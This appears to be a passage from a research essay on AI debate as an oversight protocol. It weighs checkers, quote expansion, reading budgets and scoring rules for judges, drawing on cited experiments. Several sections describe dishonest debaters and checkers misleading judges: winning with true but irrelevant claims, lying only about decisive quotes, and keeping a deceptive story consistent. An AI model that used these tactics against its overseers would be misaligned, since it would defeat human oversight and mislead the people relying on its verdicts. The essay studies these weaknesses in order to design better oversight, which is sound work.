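The answers are also sometimes wrong. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026), a preprint from the company Hosho, reports a test in which three models looked for errors in text that other models had written from a source. Each model's score was the average of the share of flawed items it flagged and the share of sound items it left alone, so chance is 50%. The three models scored 77.5–79.5% with the source and 56.5–58.7% without it. The most expensive model cost more than ten times as much as the least expensive,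 but the worst model with the source beat the best model without it. Protocol designers should therefore make sure that the checker has the text before they pay for a more capable checker.

Suppose that a checker catches 78% of misleading quotes and clears 78% of fair ones, and that 30% of all quotes are misleading. A quote then has a 60% chance of being misleading if the checker objects to it and an 11% chance if the checker clears it. Both answers are useful, but a judge who treats them as certain will reject a good deal of honest evidence. The 78% is only a stand-in, since it comes from finding unsupported statements, which is a different task from finding misleading quotes.

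The checker can cite a sentence from the source along with its yes or no. When Kumar and colleagues numbered the source's sentences and required the model to cite one for each complaint, false complaints fell from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer. For a quote, a program could confirm that the cited sentence exists and show it to the judge. In Mara's case, this gives the judge 80 more characters to read. The cited sentence is like an attachment, except that someone with no side in the debate chose it.

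### An experiment with a limited number of checks

In 2026, a researcher working alone tested checks of this kind and published the results online. The researcher used Claude Opus 4.6 to write page-length descriptions of three invented continents, covering their political systems, histories and unresolved problems. Each of the 106 questions had a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. One was whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened the economic position of a state called the Ossene Compact relative to a rival. To answer correctly, a reader had to combine several facts from the description.

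Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, which could both read the description, debated each question for three rounds. The researcher generated three debates per question, 318 in all. The judge, either the same 70B model or a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, read the debate but not the description.

Before deciding, the judge could put a fixed number of questions to another copy of the 70B model (the checker), which had the description. Each question had to be about whether the text supported an assertion from the debate. The checker was supposed to answer "yes" if the text supported the assertion, "no" if the text contradicted it, and "not addressed" otherwise. The table shows how often the dishonest debater won.

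| Questions allowed | 70B judge | 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | Not tested |

Both judges did worse with one, two or five questions than with none. The 70B judge's wrong verdicts rose from about 6 to 28 when it could ask one question, an increase that is hard to attribute to chance. For the 8B judge, the increases at one and five questions are small enough that chance could explain them.

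The perfect score at 20 questions is weak evidence that many checks help, because it comes from only 39 debates. Judges who asked no questions had a 1.9% error rate, and a judge with that error rate would get all 39 right almost half the time.

The researcher read the debates that a judge had decided correctly when it couldn't ask questions but wrongly when it could. About 60% of the 70B judge's new errors began when it asked about a true or roughly true statement by the honest debater and the checker answered "no". In one debate, the judge asked whether the text stated that the Directorate had paid a penalty of 200 units of iron without dispute. The description states that the Directorate paid the penalty but doesn't mention whether anyone disputed it. The checker answered "no", which under its instructions meant that the text contradicted the assertion, so the honest debater appeared to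 have lied when it had only embellished a true fact.

About 80% of the 8B judge's new errors came from a different mistake. The judge asked about a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater, learned that the text supported it, and took this as a reason to believe the debater's whole argument.

Showing the judge the text would prevent most of the damage from answers like the one about the penalty. A judge who read the passage would see that the Directorate had paid and that only the words "without dispute" lacked support. Splitting the assertion in two would also help, since the checker could then answer "yes" to the payment and "not addressed" to the dispute.

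Showing a judge the text around a quote would not stop the judge from trusting a debater because of a true but irrelevant statement. If the debater quotes an irrelevant passage fairly, expanding the quote confirms the debater's honesty, and the judge may still give the debater undeserved credit. Labeling the quote as verified carries the same risk.

The experiment used models that were small and old by 2026 standards, partly because they were cheap to run. The debates were also easy. The 70B judge was right 98% of the time without reading any of the description, so checks could hardly improve its verdicts but could easily make them worse. The researcher didn't test a judge who could read the whole description, which would have been a useful comparison since each was only a page long. The results show that a few unreliable checks can hurt, but the size of the effect may be different with stronger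 models or harder questions.

Kumar and colleagues also found that unreliable feedback was worse than none, in their case when a model revised its own answers in response to a judge's reports. On a test of following instructions, the share of requirements that the answers met fell from 84% to 70% when the judge had not seen the task. Telling the model to revise without giving it a report raised the share to 87%.

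### Choosing what to check

A perfect checker can't help much if the judge asks about the wrong things. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, asked 106 freelancers to answer 48 two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants read an answer from GPT-4 and then researched it online for about 20 minutes. They knew the model was usually but not always right, and its accuracy was 75%. Half of them also received six questions written by GPT-4 that they could look into.

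The suggestions did not help. Participants who received them were right 73% of the time, and the others 74%. In both groups, research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Their written explanations suggest this happened because many had found nothing that contradicted the answer and counted that as support for it.

Finding no problem is good evidence only if the search would probably have found one that existed. Experts judged that, on average, 39% of the questions GPT-4 suggested for its 12 wrong answers would steer a non-expert towards the right answer. Even among the questions GPT-4 marked as high priority, the share was only 55%.

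Suppose a judge's context checks are equally unreliable, catching 39% of misleading quotes and never raising a false alarm. If 30% of quotes are misleading, a check that finds nothing lowers the probability that the quote is misleading only from 30% to 21%. A judge who then considers the quote safe is putting too much weight on the check.

*JudgmentLens* (2026), a study of software for reading long court judgments, describes the same burden. Novices could ask an AI system about a judgment, but they still had to work out what to ask and check the answers against the document.

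*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), the longer version of the freelancer study, also describes an attempt to avoid the choice by checking everything. A program split each answer into single claims, looked each one up online and labelled it as supported, unsupported or irrelevant. A language model then combined the labels into a verdict. This method was no more accurate than asking a model the question directly.

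Hearing from the other side may help more. In another experiment in the longer version, 192 people questioned GPT-3.5 before answering. Half of them first read arguments the model had written for both answers. This half was no more accurate overall than the others, but did better on questions the model had got wrong. The researchers had not planned this comparison in advance, so it needs repeating, but the result fits the idea that a judge checks more usefully after an opponent has pointed out what might be wrong.

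### Checking the checker

If the debater who chose a quote also answers the questions about it, the judge has to rely on someone with an answer to defend, as the judge did in the "Muck Man" consultancy. A separate checker has no answer to defend but can still misread the passage, and a copy of the debaters' model may miss the same things they do.

One safeguard is to ask several checkers and take the majority answer. If three checkers are each right 78% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 88% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is still right only 78% of the time.

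Models may not be independent enough. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested groups of three to seven judges on debates about science and technology with no hidden text. With weighted voting, human judges' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. No way of combining model judges significantly improved the group's accuracy, even with more judges. Discussion could also do harm in groups of similar judges, where a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer adopted the right one. The pattern was reversed in diverse groups. A protocol with several checkers should therefore use different models and collect their answers separately.

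Questioning one checker in several ways can expose contradictions. In the experiment with GPT-3.5, participants answered correctly in 72 cases where the model, when asked directly, had not. In 40 of these, the participant had led the model to contradict itself, pieced the answer together from different questions, or both. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a model that deceives competently and keeps its story consistent.

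The judge can also read some of the passages and compare their own view with the checker's. If the checker is wrong 5% of the time, ten random comparisons have a 40% chance of revealing at least one error, and 59 comparisons have a 95% chance. But a dishonest checker could answer honestly about ordinary quotes and lie only about the few that decide a debate, and random comparisons would probably miss those lies.

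The two sides in a debate can narrow down what needs checking. Holland and colleagues analyse a protocol called debate with cross-examination, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2024. One side makes a series of claims about the steps of a long computation, and the other side can stop the debate by challenging one of them. The judge then settles that claim using an oracle, a source of answers that the theory takes as given, and the side that is right about the claim wins. The judge needs few answers from the oracle even when the computation is very long.

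For quotes, each debater would assert that the surrounding text doesn't change what their quote shows, and a checker would read the passage only if the opponent disagreed. What gets checked would then no longer depend on the judge's suspicions. However, a single wrong answer, like the one about the Directorate's penalty, could decide the whole debate. Because so few passages would need checking, several careful human readers could check each disputed one.

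## Weighing the context restored against the reading added

A judge with a fixed reading budget can't use every kind of context request on every quote, so it matters how much context each kind restores relative to the text it adds. No published experiment appears to have measured this directly, by comparing judges who can request context with otherwise identical judges who can't. Any estimate therefore has to combine arithmetic with results from related experiments.

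### The size of the reading burden

On average, judges in the New York University debates saw 3.5% of a 27,700-character story, or about 970 characters. Suppose that these characters came from eight quotes, that a program expands each quote to a 700-character paragraph, and that the story has four equal chapters. The table compares these amounts with those for a 500,000-character novel with 25,000-character chapters. The figures are illustrative, and the times assume that a person reads 1,400 characters (about 250 words) a minute.

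| What the judge reads | Characters | Share of the story | Share of the novel | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight quotes | 970 | 3.5% | 0.2% | 40 seconds |
| Eight paragraphs | 5,600 | 20% | 1% | 4 minutes |
| One chapter of the story | 6,925 | 25% | – | 5 minutes |
| One chapter of the novel | 25,000 | – | 5% | 18 minutes |
| The whole story | 27,700 | 100% | – | 20 minutes |
| The whole novel | 500,000 | – | 100% | 6 hours |

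Eight paragraphs take four minutes to read whether they come from the novel or the story, though they make up a smaller percentage of the novel. One chapter of the novel is almost as long as the entire story.

Four minutes is also long compared with the debates. The two debaters together wrote about 1,300 characters per round, including quotes, and debates averaged 2.7 rounds, so the judge read roughly 3,600 characters of argument. Expanding all eight quotes would add 4,630 characters, more than doubling the reading. If only one of the eight quotes is misleading, seven-eighths of the added text surrounds fair quotes. Expanding just two disputed quotes would add about 1,160 characters. The total also falls when several quotes come from the same paragraph, since the program needs to show that paragraph only once.

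### When a request is worth another round

Michael and colleagues gave their judges a score that put a price on continuing:

> Score = log₂(final credence in the right answer) − 0.05 × (number of times the judge continued)

A judge who ends at 50% loses one point, and a judge who is certain and right loses only the points deducted for continuing. Under the logarithmic rule, judges lose many points for confident mistakes, so they get the best average score by reporting what they believe.

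The rule makes it possible to work out when a context request pays. Let *p* be the judge's current credence in the answer they favour. The judge's remaining uncertainty, in bits, is:

> *H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

This is 1 bit at 50% and 0 at certainty. A judge who stops now can expect to lose *H*(*p*) points. Now suppose that a request costs one more round, and that the window settles the matter with probability *r* and otherwise teaches the judge nothing. Leaving aside earlier charges, the expected scores are:

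> Stopping: −*H*(*p*)
>
> Making the request: −(1 − *r*)*H*(*p*) − 0.05

The request gains *rH*(*p*) and costs 0.05, so it pays when:

> *r* > 0.05 / *H*(*p*)

A judge who is 60% confident in an answer has 0.97 bits of uncertainty left and should ask for the surrounding context if it has more than about a 5% chance of settling the question. At 90% confidence the threshold is 11%, and at 98% it is 35%. Above about 99.4%, even context that is sure to settle the question isn't worth the added reading.

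The researchers chose a penalty of 0.05 because a judge at 90% confidence offsets it by gaining only two percentage points. Debates between people gave judges an average of 0.09 bits per round, more than enough to offset the penalty, but consultancies with human consultants gave only 0.01. The average judge in those consultancies scored −1.24 and would have scored −1 by answering 50% at the start and stopping. On average, then, asking a possibly dishonest consultant for more text doesn't help a judge enough to offset the penalty.

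The judge in the "Muck Man" consultancy was an exception. The judge would have scored −0.86 by stopping at the initial credence of 55%, but ended at 90% after nine speeches and scored about −0.60, including the charges. Had the judge given up after the fifth speech, when the consultant had pushed the credence down to 25%, the score would have been −2.25. A program that returned the missing text at the first request would have avoided most of the charges and the risk of stopping at 25%.

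### What the calculation leaves out

The score deducts points for each round, regardless of length, so asking for a chapter lowers it no more than asking for a sentence. Suppose instead that it deducted 0.05 points for every 1,319 characters read, the average amount that debaters wrote in a round. The table shows how likely a window of context must be to settle the matter for reading it to be worth the deduction.

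| Judge's credence | Flat charge of 0.05 | 700-character paragraph | 6,925-character chapter | 25,000-character chapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5% | 3% | 27% | 98% |
| 90% | 11% | 6% | 56% | Never pays |
| 98% | 35% | 19% | Never pays | Never pays |

With this penalty on added reading, a paragraph is worth requesting for almost any judge who has doubts, but a chapter of a novel is worth requesting only if the judge's confidence is close to 50% and the judge is nearly sure the chapter contains the answer.

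The calculation also assumes that the judge reads the window correctly. Suppose a window that seems to settle the matter moves the judge to 98%, but the judge misunderstands such windows one time in twenty. Under the flat charge, the threshold for a judge at 90% then rises from 11% to 31%, and a judge already at 98% would do better not to look. Judges can misread even very short texts. In the debate about "The Cool War", the judge complained that one side had not mentioned weapons, although that side's first quote mentioned a cache of small arms. The judge admitted the mistake in the next turn, a week later.

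The formula also leaves out fatigue. It counts the reading added by the tenth window the same as that added by the first, though a tired judge is more likely to skim the tenth.

The formula undervalues requests because it gives no value to a window that reveals nothing wrong, which is still some evidence that the quote is fair. Suppose a judge is 90% confident in an answer and expects the window to expose it with probability *d* if it is wrong, and to show nothing unusual if it is right. Once clean windows are counted as evidence, the request is worth making when *d* reaches about 15%. The chance that the window exposes the answer is then only 1.5%, because the answer is probably right, but each clean window justifies slightly more confidence. The gain depends on the judge increasing their confidence by the right amount, which the freelancers who researched GPT-4's answers often failed to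 do.

### Judges who stop too early

Judges often stopped when the study's own scoring rule gave them good reason to continue. They stopped after one round in 25% of the debates they got wrong, although Michael and colleagues had expected a score penalty of 0.05 to be low enough to prevent this. The researchers suggest that judges were also deterred by the time and effort of judging another round, which the study had not taken into account. Judges were paid by the hour regardless of their score, so the score affected only their place on a leaderboard.

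Overconfidence probably contributed too. When judges of human debates gave an answer a credence of 95% or more, they were right only 88% of the time. A judge who reports 98% but has an 88% chance of being right will think a request needs a 35% chance of settling the matter to be worth making, when the true threshold is 7%. Such judges will skip many worthwhile requests.

The 25% figure covers only debates that the judge got wrong. Without knowing how many correct verdicts also came after one round, we can't say how much stopping early raised the risk of error. The researchers propose a compulsory extra round or a larger reward for being right. For missing context, a quicker remedy is to let a program answer requests within the round, so the judge doesn't have to wait for and read another pair of speeches.

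### Judges with the whole text but little time

An experiment can show the judge the whole text and limit reading time instead. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, gave crowdworkers 90 seconds with a QuALITY story, typically of about 5,000 words. At 250 words a minute, they could read about 7% of a story that long.

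Freelance writers who had read the stories wrote arguments of up to 500 characters for a right and a wrong answer, and chose one to three short snippets to support each. The 194 crowdworkers then chose between the two answers under three conditions:

- With the story alone, they were least accurate and took a median of 69 seconds.
- With the story and the snippets, they were most accurate and took 54 seconds.
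- With the story, the snippets and the arguments, they were less accurate than with snippets alone and took 57 seconds.

This experiment comes closer than most to testing expansion. When a judge clicked a snippet, the story scrolled to that passage and highlighted it, so the judge could see its context and position. But both conditions with snippets had this feature, so the results can't separate the benefit of the selected words from the benefit of seeing them in place.

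Most workers finished before the time ran out, and in a pilot, giving them 120 seconds instead of 60 made almost no difference. The pay may help explain this. Workers earned 15 cents per question plus 40 cents for a right answer, so random guessing earned 35 cents on average and 65% accuracy earned 41. The researchers included attention checks, but workers gained little by using the full time to look up context.

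In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn’t Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tried again with counter-arguments and more time. They chose the better half of a pool of 32 judges and allowed five minutes per judgment, enough to read about a quarter of a story. All judges had the story and snippets and could abstain. The table shows the judges' answers after the second round, first with a weak incentive to abstain when unsure and then with a stronger one.

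| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak incentive, no arguments | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| Weak incentive, arguments | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
| Strong incentive, no arguments | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| Strong incentive, arguments | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

The arguments made no statistically significant difference to accuracy. Encouraging judges to abstain led to fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones. A judge who has run out of reading budget may still do better to abstain than to guess.

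Michael and colleagues, whose debates did help judges, point to three differences between the studies. Their debates could always continue for another round, so a debater had to expect a reply to any lie. Their judges could ask questions. Their judges could also see only what the debaters quoted, whereas a judge who can skim the story may learn more from it than from the arguments and pay the arguments little attention. Because the studies differ in all three ways, nobody knows which matters most.

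If the third explanation is right, showing more of the source makes the debate itself less useful. This wouldn't matter if the judge could read everything, but a judge who can only skim might ignore an opponent who knows exactly where the decisive context is. Showing text around particular quotes therefore seems safer than opening the whole document, though neither study tested this.

### How added text affects model judges

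A model can read a paragraph almost instantly, so its reading budget depends less on time than on whether extra text makes it less accurate. Assuming the same ratio of characters to tokens as in the New York University stories, eight paragraphs are about 1,300 tokens, a chapter of the novel is about 5,700 and the whole novel is about 114,000.

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, inserted irrelevant text between a problem and the question about it. With inputs extended to 30,000 tokens, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters could still copy out 970 of 1,000 problems exactly, but its accuracy fell by 24.2%. Larger models gave mixed results when the researchers instead inserted 30,000 tokens of blank space. GPT-4o lost 7 points on school mathematics and 1 point on a general knowledge test, while Gemini gained 6 points on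 the mathematics.

Du and colleagues concluded that length alone lowers accuracy. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) disputes this. In its tests, adding 32,000 tokens of neutral text did not lower a small model's accuracy. When the added text was statements in the same format as the evidence, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% at lengths of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. Du and colleagues had also found a drop when they hid the irrelevant text from the model, but in the newer tests hiding the text by itself lowered accuracy by 46 points, while leaving the same text visible did not lower it.

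This matters for expansions because the text around a quote usually involves the same characters and events, and may contain several statements that seem to answer the question. A long window could therefore confuse a model more than the same amount of unrelated text, although the test used statements in a fixed format, which are much simpler than a story.

Newer models seem to handle long inputs better. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) reports a test on visual puzzles in which the researchers padded the input with other, unsolved puzzles. When the input grew from about 99,000 to 790,000 tokens, GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 44.2% to 42.0% and GPT-5.4's from 28.2% to 24.6%. Neither drop was statistically significant. However, the shortest input was already almost as long as a novel, so the test doesn't show how the first 99,000 tokens affected accuracy.

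In *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models* (2026), irrelevant text also did much more harm on questions that require combining facts than on questions that a single passage answers. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) found that models were usually less accurate at 8,000 and 16,000 tokens than at 2,000, even though the evidence was always present. Eight expanded paragraphs come to under 2,000 tokens, but a chapter of the novel is in the range where accuracy began to fall.

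In *Narrative World Model*, Saifullah, Kornmaier and colleagues (2026) made the measurement closest to debates about stories. They wrote 176 questions about five serialised novels and had Claude Opus 4.8 answer them from different selections of text. Each question required evidence from at least two chapters.

| What the model received | Typical length | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Only the chapters with the evidence | 14,000 characters | 100% |
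| All chapters up to that point | 80,000 tokens, or over 300,000 characters | 85.2% |
| Notes on the story, selected to fit the question | 12,000 characters | 89.8% |
| Notes on the story in chapter order, cut off at the limit | 12,000 characters | 35.8% |

The score is perfect partly because the same model had checked the questions and answers beforehand, and the researchers dropped or flagged those that failed. Even so, the model did worse with all the chapters than with only the right ones. The last two rows show how much selection matters when the reading budget is fixed. The notes in chapter order usually stopped after about three chapters, so most of the missing facts were in the part the model never saw. In a debate, the opponent can select the context for the judge to read.

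A little context can also help a model. In *Context-Aware Multimodal Claim Verification in Spoken Dialogues*, Chun, Zhang and Lee (2026) trained a small model to tell true from false political claims in invented conversations, and varied how much of the conversation it was given. They measured how often it ranked a true claim above a false one, which guessing would do 50% of the time.

| Text around the claim | True claim ranked higher |
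|---|---|
| None | 74.6% |
| One sentence on each side | 76.7% |
| Two sentences on each side | 78.0% |
| Whole conversation | 81.9% |

The first gains in accuracy are small compared with the variation between training runs, and on a second measure of accuracy, one sentence of context on each side was slightly worse than none. The conversations averaged only eight sentences, so even the whole conversation is about the length of a long paragraph. The result supports short expansions but is not evidence about chapter-length ones.

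If a window has to be long, the model can first copy out the relevant passages and then answer with them directly before the question. Du and colleagues used this method to improve GPT-4o's results by up to 4% on a test with long inputs. For a judge, the copied passages would also show which part of the window it relied on, and a program could verify them.

### Which move to try first

When several moves might settle a question, the order affects how much the judge has to read. Suppose that move A settles the matter with probability *r*ᴀ and adds *c*ᴀ characters, that move B does so with *r*ʙ and *c*ʙ, and that the two chances are independent. The judge stops as soon as one succeeds. The expected reading is then:

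> A first: *c*ᴀ + (1 − *r*ᴀ)*c*ʙ
>
> B first: *c*ʙ + (1 − *r*ʙ)*c*ᴀ

The judge should begin with the move that has the best chance of settling the matter per character read. If *r* is a move's chance of settling the matter and *c* is the number of characters it adds, starting with A means less reading on average when *r*ᴀ/*c*ᴀ is greater than *r*ʙ/*c*ʙ. For example, a 700-character paragraph around the quote might have a 30% chance of settling the matter, and a 6,925-character chapter elsewhere in the story a 60% chance. If the judge reads the second text only when the first doesn't settle the matter, starting with the paragraph takes about 5,500 characters on average, and starting with the chapter about 7,200.

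The table compares the context each move can restore with the reading it adds. The entries on context are inferences from how the moves work and from the experiments above, and the lengths follow the earlier illustrations.

| Move | Context beside the quote | Distant context | Context spread over the text | Absent evidence | Characters the judge reads | Who must know where to look | Main abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
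| Location | No | Only the order of events | No | No | About 10 per quote | The judge | Making too much of order or distance |
| Attachment | Yes | No, unless the rules allow distant text | A small part | No | Up to 400 per side | The opponent | Distracting the judge or casting doubt on fair quotes |
| Expansion to a paragraph | Usually | No | A small part | No | About 700 per quote | The judge, or nobody if it is automatic | Choosing quotes whose decisive context lies outside the window |
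| Expansion to a chapter | Yes | If it is in the same chapter | Part of it | Only for that chapter | 6,925 or 25,000 | The judge, roughly | Burying the decisive context in other text |
| Question to an outside checker | Yes | If the checker reads far enough | Poorly, with yes-or-no answers | Possibly, but models often miss omissions | Under 100 | The judge, who writes the question | Giving a wrong or dishonest answer |

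Judging by the table, a debate about a short story should show every quote's position, which adds about 80 characters for eight quotes, and then let the opponent attach text. If a quote is still in dispute, the judge should expand it to a paragraph before asking for a chapter. Expanding all eight quotes is hard to justify because it takes nearly as much reading as a whole chapter. A judge who is still undecided could read the entire story in about 20 minutes, which may be quicker than several more rounds. Although experiments have to forbid this, an overseer with a short document could read all of it.

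In a long book, decisive context is more likely to be far from the quote, and the judge is unlikely to find it alone. The judge should again get each quote's position first, preferably with a chapter number. The opponent then needs to be able to quote from anywhere in the book as well as attach neighbouring text. The judge can still read the paragraphs around disputed quotes, at about half a minute each. If a whole chapter might matter, an outside checker should read it and return the sentence that supports its answer. The judge should then read that sentence, because a few unreliable yes-or-no checks made judges less accurate in the experiment with invented continents.

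A quote's position is little help to a judge of a single factored step who has no other quotes to compare it with. This judge is also less likely to notice that something is wrong, so each quote should automatically come with its surrounding paragraph and a statement of how the main argument uses the quote. If the protocol has an opposing expert, that expert's rebuttal comes next. A separate checker can look for distant context.
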